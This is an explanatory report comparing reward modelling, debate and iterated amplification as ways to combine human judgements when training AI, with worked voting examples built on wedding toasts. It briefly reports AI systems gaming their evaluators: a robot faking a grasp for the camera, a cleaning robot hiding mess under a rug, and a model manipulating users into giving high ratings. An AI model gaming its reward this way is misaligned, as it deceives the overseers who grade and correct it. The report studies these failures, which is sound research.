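# Combining human judgements to train AI: reward modelling, debate and iterated amplification compared

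## What does it mean to combine human judgements when training an AI system?

To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, after which it can plausibly continue almost any passage. They then train it further to behave as they want, for instance to answer questions and to refuse to help with a burglary. This further training requires some way of grading behaviour. For much of what people want from a chatbot, the grades come directly or indirectly from people who compared examples and said which they thought were better. One opinion about one example is of little use alone, so developers collect many and combine them into a single training signal, which is whatever the training process pushes the model to increase or reproduce. The procedure for combining opinions is called an aggregation rule, and it determines how much each person's opinion counts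 when opinions conflict.

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training by trial and error. The model being trained is called the policy. It is a rule that takes a situation, such as a user's question or the position of a robot's joints, and produces a response. The reward signal is a number that grades the response. An algorithm uses this number to adjust the policy's internal parameters so that highly graded responses become more likely. This process works the same way however the number is produced. In the game of Go, a short program can count the score. Most tasks have no such program, but as Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei write in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), "in reality the training signal has to come from somewhere."

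Human judgement can supply a training signal because people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from an evaluator's choices. The evaluator watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, about 900 times in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, a formula that multiplied a measure of backward roll by terms for height and movement. The robot trained on this formula also flipped, but less elegantly.

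A tactful reply is harder to define than a backflip. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that judgements about a chatbot's answers rest on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs that are virtually impossible to write down formally. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can do without human graders. But such checks become harder to build as tasks grow more complex, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), and many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so a person still has to look at the output.

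However, people are too slow to judge everything a system does. While the evaluator made those 900 choices, the simulated robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch in that time. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the evaluator's choices, and used it to score everything the evaluator never saw. Even with one evaluator and one task, they had to combine 900 separate answers into one scoring function.

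### Disagreement and checking

As more people take part and the tasks get harder, "combining judgements" describes two different problems. They are easy to confuse because both involve turning many judgements into one signal.

Suppose an uncle has drafted two wedding toasts, one full of jokes and one solemn, and asks ten relatives which he should give. Six prefer the jokes. All ten have read and understood both toasts, and more study wouldn't change the minds of the other four, because they want something different from a toast. The uncle can give only one, so he needs a rule for turning ten preferences into one choice. We call this the disagreement problem. He could follow the majority or choose whichever toast nobody would hate, and these rules may give different answers.

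Now suppose that one of the relatives is buying a house and receives a sixty-page survey, which concludes that the building is sound. She knows that she wants a sound house, but she cannot tell whether the conclusion is correct, because it depends on the roof, the wiring and the foundations, and she understands none of them well enough. She could have a roofer check the roof and an electrician check the wiring, and then combine their reports. In this situation, which we will call the checking problem, the judgements she has to combine concern different parts of one answer.

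A remedy for differences in taste does little to correct mistakes, and vice versa. Asking a hundred house-buyers to vote on a survey doesn't help if they all know equally little about roofs and the survey misleads them all in the same way. Dividing a wedding toast into paragraphs and sending each to a specialist won't settle whether the toast should be funny. When annotators split six to four, the split doesn't show whether the four have different tastes or have made a mistake.

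Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and assumes their conflicting preferences are noisy readings of one shared truth. When the conflict is real, they argue, fitting a reward model goes beyond statistical estimation and amounts to choosing a collective preference on everyone's behalf, a choice that is hard to see from outside.

The checking problem also showed up early. In the 2017 work, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only looked as if it was grasping it. The evaluators agreed on what they wanted, but they could not judge depth from a flat picture. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

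Rater errors are harder to correct on most tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues gave people 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The most popular answer among three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of them. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models err, so the figure doesn't estimate how often raters go wrong in ordinary work, but it does show that a vote can leave a large share of errors uncorrected.

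Many real questions involve both problems. Which of two transit designs is better for a city depends partly on forecasts and construction costs that no one person can check in full, and partly on how much weight to give commuters against pensioners who need a stop near the clinic. *Iterated Amplification and Debate*, a set of slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, lists the difficulty of evaluating complex tasks separately from the difficulty of specifying human values. This distinction is useful because a method can solve one problem without addressing the other.

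### Three methods from 2017 and 2018

Learning from comparisons, or reward modelling, is the method behind the backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cites a long line of earlier work on learning a reward from human choices. It reduced the human feedback required enough to make the method practical for modern systems. On simulated robots and Atari video games, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. The reward model turned their choices into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one clip to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

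The problem of disagreement already appears on a small scale in the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator would answer at random, and when human feedback on the Atari games did slightly worse than feedback computed from the true score, they named inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason. Treating disagreement as error is reasonable for a video game, where answers can be checked against a score, but it is less clearly fair to the relatives who wanted a solemn toast.

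Debate followed in May 2018, when *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in short alternating statements before a human judge. The judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and only the winner earns the reward. In one example, the systems debate where someone should go on holiday, with one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, but the first system objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports beforehand. The proposal depends on the claim that, in such a contest, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say must be tested by experiment in each setting.

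*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, October 2018) introduced iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones, giving those to copies of the current model and combining the replies. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the better model. In the transit system example, the copies might separately estimate costs, look for risks and assess how well each design serves different groups, while the person decides how to weigh the results. The paper's own experiments used five small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. They therefore tested whether the training process is stable and efficient, but not whether people can divide up a real problem in this way.

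Christiano and Amodei co-wrote all three papers. The first was a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, while the other two came from OpenAI alone, and Irving and colleagues report that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. They also describe the problem that connects the methods, using tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest are tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as picking up a block, and a model can learn these by imitation. The next are tasks that a person cannot perform but can judge, like the robot's backflip, and learning from comparisons suits these. In still harder tasks, the person cannot judge the result without help, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. Christiano and colleagues call some of these tasks "beyond human scale", and they warn against the usual solution of rewarding a measurable substitute. A model trained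 hard on users' reported satisfaction, for instance, may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Debate and amplification were both meant for tasks too hard for people to judge directly, but their inventors did not see them as replacements for reward modelling. Because judging every debate would take too much human time, Irving and colleagues suggested that a model trained to predict the judge's verdicts, like the 2017 reward model, could decide most of them. In the October 2018 post, OpenAI likewise described amplification as building on the earlier work on human feedback, and said it had so far explored all of these methods only in a preliminary way.

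The shared problem was thus the checking problem, with little attention to disagreement between judges. The amplification paper assumes a single human expert, and lists as an advantage over human organisations that copies of one model don't have conflicting preferences. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges, but only to correct for judges who hold on to false beliefs. Neither paper explains what to do if two well-informed judges want different transit systems.

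### Scalable oversight, and what developers use in 2026

This line of research is usually called scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which has Amodei and Christiano among its authors, introduces it with a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot would aim for a result the user would approve of after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the robot learns from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and may then score well by hiding the mess under a rug. In this version of the problem, the user could judge the work properly but doesn't have time to do so often.

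Six years later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires, so the shortage is of human ability rather than time. This is now the more common sense, and in this report the term means methods intended to keep supervision reliable on tasks that people cannot check unaided. The change in definition affects which methods count as scalable oversight. A reward model that extends 900 human choices to 70 hours of behaviour deals well with a shortage of time, but it does not help an evaluator who cannot tell a sound answer from an unsound one, and it will learn that evaluator's mistakes.

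Sandwiching is a proposed way to test methods for supervising systems more capable than people, before such systems exist. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable results out of the model without expert help, and the experts or an answer key are then used to check how well they did. In a first trial by Bowman and colleagues, participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that they knew might be wrong. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial mainly showed that such experiments are possible, since it had results from only four people on each of two tasks and tested no technique beyond ordinary conversation with the chatbot.

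Of the three methods, only learning from comparisons is in everyday use in 2026. In its full form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare responses, a reward model learns from their choices, and the policy trains to score well on the reward model. Shi and colleagues write that AI oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement". Among the methods that depend on it, they name RLHF and constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against principles written by people. Developers' accounts tend to be less specific. In its 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists information from users and human trainers among the model's training data and says that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, but does not explain how it combines different people's judgements.

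AI judges also do part of this grading. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the reward in place of a human annotator. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that this method could become the dominant way to train models on tasks without a known right answer. People then influence the training less directly, by choosing the judge and writing its instructions.

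Debate and iterated amplification are mainly used in research. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a capable model by debate, but as an experiment, on mathematics problems whose answers they already knew and could use to measure the result. A review from the following month, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), still describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical, which is a little harsh given that experiment but fair for debate on open-ended work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, go further and state that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. They are arguing for a different safeguard, in which auditors examine whether staff understand their own systems, and the public record is an imperfect guide to what laboratories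 do internally.

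## How does reward modelling turn many people's choices into one score?

Reward modelling usually takes four steps. Developers sample responses from a model, collect people's choices between them, fit a score to those choices, and train the model to produce responses that score higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3, its 2020 language model, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper is still a useful guide because developers now publish much less about how they do reward modelling.

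### Sampling responses and collecting choices

Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors using a screening test. For about 13,000 prompts, the contractors wrote out in full the kind of answer the team wanted, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, produces a model that follows instructions fairly well, known as the reference model. It later generates the responses that annotators compare. It is also the starting point for the policy, which may not move too far from it.

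For each prompt $x$, the developers then draw several responses from the model and ask an annotator which is best. The InstructGPT contractors ranked the responses to about 33,000 prompts. Developers usually split a ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses becomes six choices. This produces a long list of entries, each with a prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$.

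Someone also has to choose which responses to compare. According to Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, the standard practice since 2017 has been to pair them at random, which wastes a lot of annotators' time. In their simulations with 100 items, a tournament that favoured pairs with uncertain outcomes needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with the usual fit needed more than 17,500 to outperform the tournament. But the simulation gave every item one true value, which all the simulated critics perceived with some noise, so it measures how quickly a method finds an answer people agree on and doesn't apply to people who want different things.

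### Fitting the score

The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model. If $y \succ y'$ means that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the model assumes that

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a lead in score into a probability of winning. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only differences in score matter, so adding ten to every score would leave these probabilities the same.

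The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the following total, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Each entry in the list adds a penalty, which is small if the reward model gave a high probability to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. In the second case, training pushes the two scores strongly towards the opposite order. Adding up the penalties combines the annotators' choices. Every choice counts once, whoever made it, so an annotator who labels twice as many pairs contributes twice as many penalties to the sum.

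If many annotators judge the same pair and a share $\eta$ of them choose the first response, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, as An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note in *Differential Voting*. A 60% majority produces a gap of 0.41, a 90% majority a gap of 2.2, and an even split no gap. If everyone agrees, no finite gap is best, because widening it always reduces the penalty further. In practice, developers stop training early or add a small extra penalty for extreme scores. With only two responses, the majority's favourite always gets the higher score.

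### Training the policy

In the last step the policy trains against the reward model on new prompts. No annotator takes part: the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used here carried no human labels. The policy $\pi$ is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma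 and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for including it. First, the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that drifts too far may find responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Second, without the penalty the policy may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

This maximisation problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

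The best policy multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Because of the exponential, small differences in score can have large effects. If one response scores 0.3 higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 1.35 when $\beta$ is 1, and by a factor of 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can grow at this stage.

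Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy round. If every score implies a best policy, then every policy implies a score, namely $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels, and the loss becomes

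$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the list of choices, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the longer pipeline on summaries and short dialogues. However, it uses the same Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy's implied score in place of the reward model's. It also makes the same assumption about annotators and gives each choice one vote, so it handles disagreement in the same way as the longer pipeline.

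### The voting rule inside the loss

Minimising this loss applies a voting rule, even though nobody has to choose one. The rule becomes visible once a prompt has three or more responses.

Fix a prompt, and let $D$ be the distribution from which the developers draw responses for comparison. The Borda score of a response, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a response drawn at random from $D$:

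$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

Halpern and colleagues consider an idealised reward model that can give each response any score. It has unlimited data, so it is fitted to the true share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair. They prove that this model ranks the responses exactly by their Borda scores, provided that the loss has a minimum at finite scores.

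The proof is short. With unlimited data the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big].$$

Take one response $y$ and change its score slightly, leaving the others alone. The loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y\succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum, with scores $r^*$, this rate must be zero for every response, and therefore

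$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big)\big] = \mathrm{Borda}(y).$$

The left side is the fitted model's predicted average win rate for $y$, and the right side is its actual average win rate. The fit must match each response's average, even if it gets individual contests wrong. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, a response's predicted average rises with its score $r^*$, so $r^*$ ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

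The equation is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 in a paper on scoring tournaments, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) carried the result over to RLHF. In a tournament, each player has a fixed strength, and the player's average result is a sensible measure of that strength. We cannot use statistics to decide whether average results are also a sensible way to settle a conflict of tastes.

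### A hundred annotators and three toasts

The uncle from the previous section asks a chatbot for a wedding toast, and it offers three. Toast A is all jokes, B mixes jokes with sincerity, and C is solemn. Of 100 annotators, 60 rank A over B over C. The other 40 dislike all-joke toasts and rank B over C over A.

In head-to-head votes A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by 60 to 40, so A is the Condorcet winner. It is also the first choice of 60 people. B beats C by 100 to 0. Averaging each toast's results against the other two gives

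- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

and B wins. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss for these hundred people, with each pair compared equally often and C's score set to zero, gives A a score of 1.24 and B a score of 1.55. The fitted scores imply the following votes:

| Contest | Annotators who prefer the first toast | Share implied by the fitted scores |
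|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Each toast's average is right, as the proof requires, but the scores reverse the result between A and B. Winning by a wide margin over C, a toast that nobody ranked first, raised B's score.

Training the policy then widens the gap between B and A. If the reference model is equally likely to produce each toast, the best policy produces B 51% of the time and A 38% when $\beta$ is 1. When $\beta$ is 0.1, it produces B about 95% of the time, although most annotators preferred A.

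The result also depends on how often C appears in the comparisons. If C made up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, A would have the higher Borda score, even with every annotator's preferences unchanged. Because the responses are sampled from the model itself, its behaviour before training partly determines whose preferences prevail afterwards.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same proportions, in which five people choose a colour, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. The outcome is not obviously bad, since B is nobody's last choice, while 40 people put A last. An uncle who wants to avoid offending anyone might well choose B. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over the backing of a narrower majority, with the familiar complaint that it rewards blandness. But the developers may never have chosen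 between broad acceptability and majority backing.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

A small change to the data reverses the result. Suppose the developers count the hundred votes on each pair before fitting and enter only the winner: A over B, A over C, B over C. Every vote share is then 1 or 0, so a response's Borda score is the fraction of its contests that it wins. A wins both of its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

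Ranking responses by the number of majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit to majority labels follows this rule. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, wins all its contests, so it gets the top score. In the toast example, A now beats every other response with certainty, so the loss has no minimum at finite scores and A's lead would keep growing as long as training continued. A small penalty on extreme scores fixes this without changing the order. The more serious problem is that a majority of 51 now produces the same label as a majority of 99.

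In practice, Halpern and colleagues report, many prominent systems take a majority vote before fitting and treat the size of the majority as noise. Xiao and colleagues add that annotation is expensive, so usually only one person labels each comparison. The share of annotators preferring a given response is then either 1 or 0, and the standard fit coincides with the Copeland rule. They regard this as largely a side effect of saving money, which could disappear if developers paid several annotators per pair.

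*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists the Borda theorem and the single-annotator result side by side. The two seem to conflict only because they start from different data. The Borda theorem concerns the preferences of the whole population, whereas Xiao and colleagues use "majority" to mean a majority of the labels collected, which may be one person's opinion. If a different randomly chosen annotator judges each pair of toasts, B wins both its contests with probability 40% and A wins both with probability 36%. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the three toasts tie. The fit therefore follows a majority of labels that is a poor guide to what most people prefer.

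A real reward model also learns from many prompts at once, scoring thousands of toasts with the same parameters. Its training data will include many contests between a funny toast and a mixed one, with each kind winning some of them. Its best prediction for the next such contest should then be close to 60%, and the fit should behave more like the Borda rule again. Neither theorem covers this case, so the safest conclusion is that current systems lie somewhere between the two rules, depending on how the developers collected and merged the labels.

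### Annotators, rubrics and AI judges in 2025 and 2026

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim that it represents human values in general. The contractors preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and contractors who had supplied no training data preferred them at about the same rate. Because this second group were also contractors, their agreement shows that the result extends to similar annotators but is little evidence that it extends further.

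The workforce has since grown and become more specialised. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups now pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists corporate staff facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a second job in the evenings, and people with recent advanced degrees who cannot find other work. Models learn from these people's judgements, and who they are depends at least as much on the job market as on any sampling plan.

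Their task has changed too. The 2026 凤凰网 article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows Katya, a pseudonym for a former content marketer who found work with the data company Mercor. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. Nobody told Katya whose model her first project was helping to train. On that project, several hundred people invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then wrote an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. One task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

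Such a list of criteria is called a rubric. According to 凤凰网, rubrics are in demand because the older method, training on ratings, produced chatbots that were good at sounding clever but not reliable enough to be useful. A computer can test code by running it, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write rubrics. A rubric may help with the checking problem, since an expert can list the errors that a hurried annotator would miss.

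A rubric does not remove the disagreement problem. A rubric for wedding toasts might give up to 6 points for humour and up to 4 for warmth. Toast A earns full marks for humour and a fifth of the marks for warmth, which gives it 6.8. Toast B earns half the marks for humour and four fifths of those for warmth, which gives it 6.2, so A wins. If the rubric instead gives up to 5 points for each, B wins by 6.5 to 6.0. Setting the weights therefore resolves disagreement about which toast is better, as the Bradley-Terry loss did for the hundred annotators, but it happens before the model produces any toasts.

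RLAIF similarly moves the human contribution to an earlier stage, when people write instructions for the AI judge. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early form in which the only human supervision was "a text rubric for the LLM's annotations". The judge's choices can go into the same loss as before, or its scores can be the reward directly. Halpern and colleagues observe that the principles used in constitutional AI are also a product of aggregation, because somebody had to choose them. They add that somebody must still decide what to do when two principles conflict.

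*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* treats each principle, such as avoiding toxicity, as a voter that prefers one response to another. The arithmetic of the toasts then applies to principles too. If a judge applied humour to 60% of comparisons and good taste to the other 40%, and these two principles ranked the toasts as the two groups of annotators did, an unrestricted fit to the judge's choices would again put B first.

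Less of the disagreement reaches the data when a judge follows a rubric or principle than when people compare answers directly. If a hundred people compare two toasts and split 60 to 40, a researcher can at least count the votes on each side. But when a reviewer settles an argument over a rubric, or a company chooses the wording of a principle, the judge receives only the outcome, and its labels don't show that anyone wanted something else.

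## What happens when annotators disagree, and do other voting rules do better?

A voting rule matters only where people disagree, and annotators disagree often. For the dataset MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that annotators favoured different answers on 39% of the pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The share was 24% in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset with three to five annotators per pair. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators each chose one of four verdicts, and all three agreed on 39% of items. Random guessing would have produced 6%. *TaP* (2025) reports higher agreement, with pairs of annotators agreeing on nearly 80% of 300 examples. The tasks and answer options differ too much to rank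 these figures.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of answer pairs that annotators disagreed on and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One wrote 356 words and the other 53, and annotators disagreed over which answer was better. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of cases in each dataset. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These cases are partly due to the checking problem, since one annotator may notice a mistake that another misses.

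The result also depends on whom the developers hire. Two of MultiPref's four annotators were ordinary crowdworkers and two were experts who had passed a screening test. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. On the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Three AI judges all agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. An AI judge's reported rate of agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans the developer recruited.

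Some disagreement is missing from preference data because annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone who had lost a relative. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models clustered in a small part of that range and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, in 60% to 80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, or none expressed an emphasis on security. Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from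 15% to 60%. The researchers used this technique in their dataset, Community Alignment.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models repeat themselves, and this can change which answer wins. Suppose the uncle's chatbot writes four versions of toast A, the one that is all jokes, but only one version each of the mixed toast B and the solemn toast C. As before, 60 of the hundred annotators rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A. Between two versions of A they split evenly. With one version of each toast, B had the highest Borda score and so won the standard fit. Now each version of A scores (3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.54 and B scores (4 × 0.4 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.52, so A wins.

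Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward modelling has this weakness in general. They propose a test for any replacement: if a new response is very close to an old one, the two should receive nearly the same score, and all the other scores should stay nearly where they were. Developers can delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch. The proposed remedy gives each response $y$ a weight $w(y)$, the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $y$ than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the weights of both responses:

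$$\mathcal{L}^w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y\succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),$$

plus a small penalty on extreme scores. The four versions of A crowd into one region and share its weight. If the three kinds of toast occupy regions of equal size, B comes first again.

The drawback is that someone must define closeness. Two toasts that differ only in the bride's name are close by most measures of text, but the uncle can use only the one with the right name.

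### Reversing a unanimous preference

Even when every annotator prefers one response to another, a trained reward model may not score the preferred response higher. It will if training can set each response's score separately, but a real reward model computes all its scores from a limited set of parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the guarantee can then fail. They studied linear reward models, which describe each response by a list of features $\phi(y)$ and score it as a weighted sum, $r_\theta(y) = \theta\cdot\phi(y)$. Training can adjust only the weights $\theta$.

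In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy give a minimal example in which a reward model reverses one of a single annotator's preferences. In a version of their example about toasts, the annotator gives humour a weight of 0.1 and warmth a weight of 1. The first toast has humour 1 and warmth 0, the second has 0 for both, and the third has humour −0.01 and warmth 0.01. She values them at 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so she prefers the first to the third and the third to the second. If the reward model's weights must form a vector of length 1, the loss is smallest when they are roughly 1 for humour and 0.004 for warmth. This is because two of her three choices favour the toast with far more humour, and the labels don't record how little she cares about humour. The model then scores the third toast at about −0.01 and the second at 0, although she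 prefers the third.

Here a rule limits the size of the weights, but disagreement among several annotators has the same effect without one. If some people prefer one toast and others prefer its rival, scoring the two very far apart incurs a large penalty for the judgements it contradicts. The fit can therefore separate scores only by a limited amount, and it uses most of that separation on differences that are large or come up often. A small difference may get none, even if everyone agrees on it.

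A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that polynomials of any fixed degree can fail, and so can small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. In their polynomial example, two thirds of the annotators rank the responses one way and the rest rank them almost exactly the other way. The two groups agree on the order of only one pair of responses, which the reward model gets wrong. These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often a large reward model makes this mistake on real data.

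The same paper finds that suitable data can partly fix the problem. For linear rewards, under further idealised assumptions, unanimity holds again if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions. Even then, the fit can still contradict a consistent set of majority preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the loss with an algorithm based on linear programming. The algorithm violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than a linear Bradley-Terry fit on both synthetic and real data, but the researchers have yet to make it efficient for large numbers of responses or extend it to non-linear rewards.

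The failure may matter more when answers are judged by written principles than when they are judged by people. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a large group of annotators will seldom be unanimous, whereas the same answer may well be better on all three of a set of principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reward model could then give the higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

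### Strength of feeling

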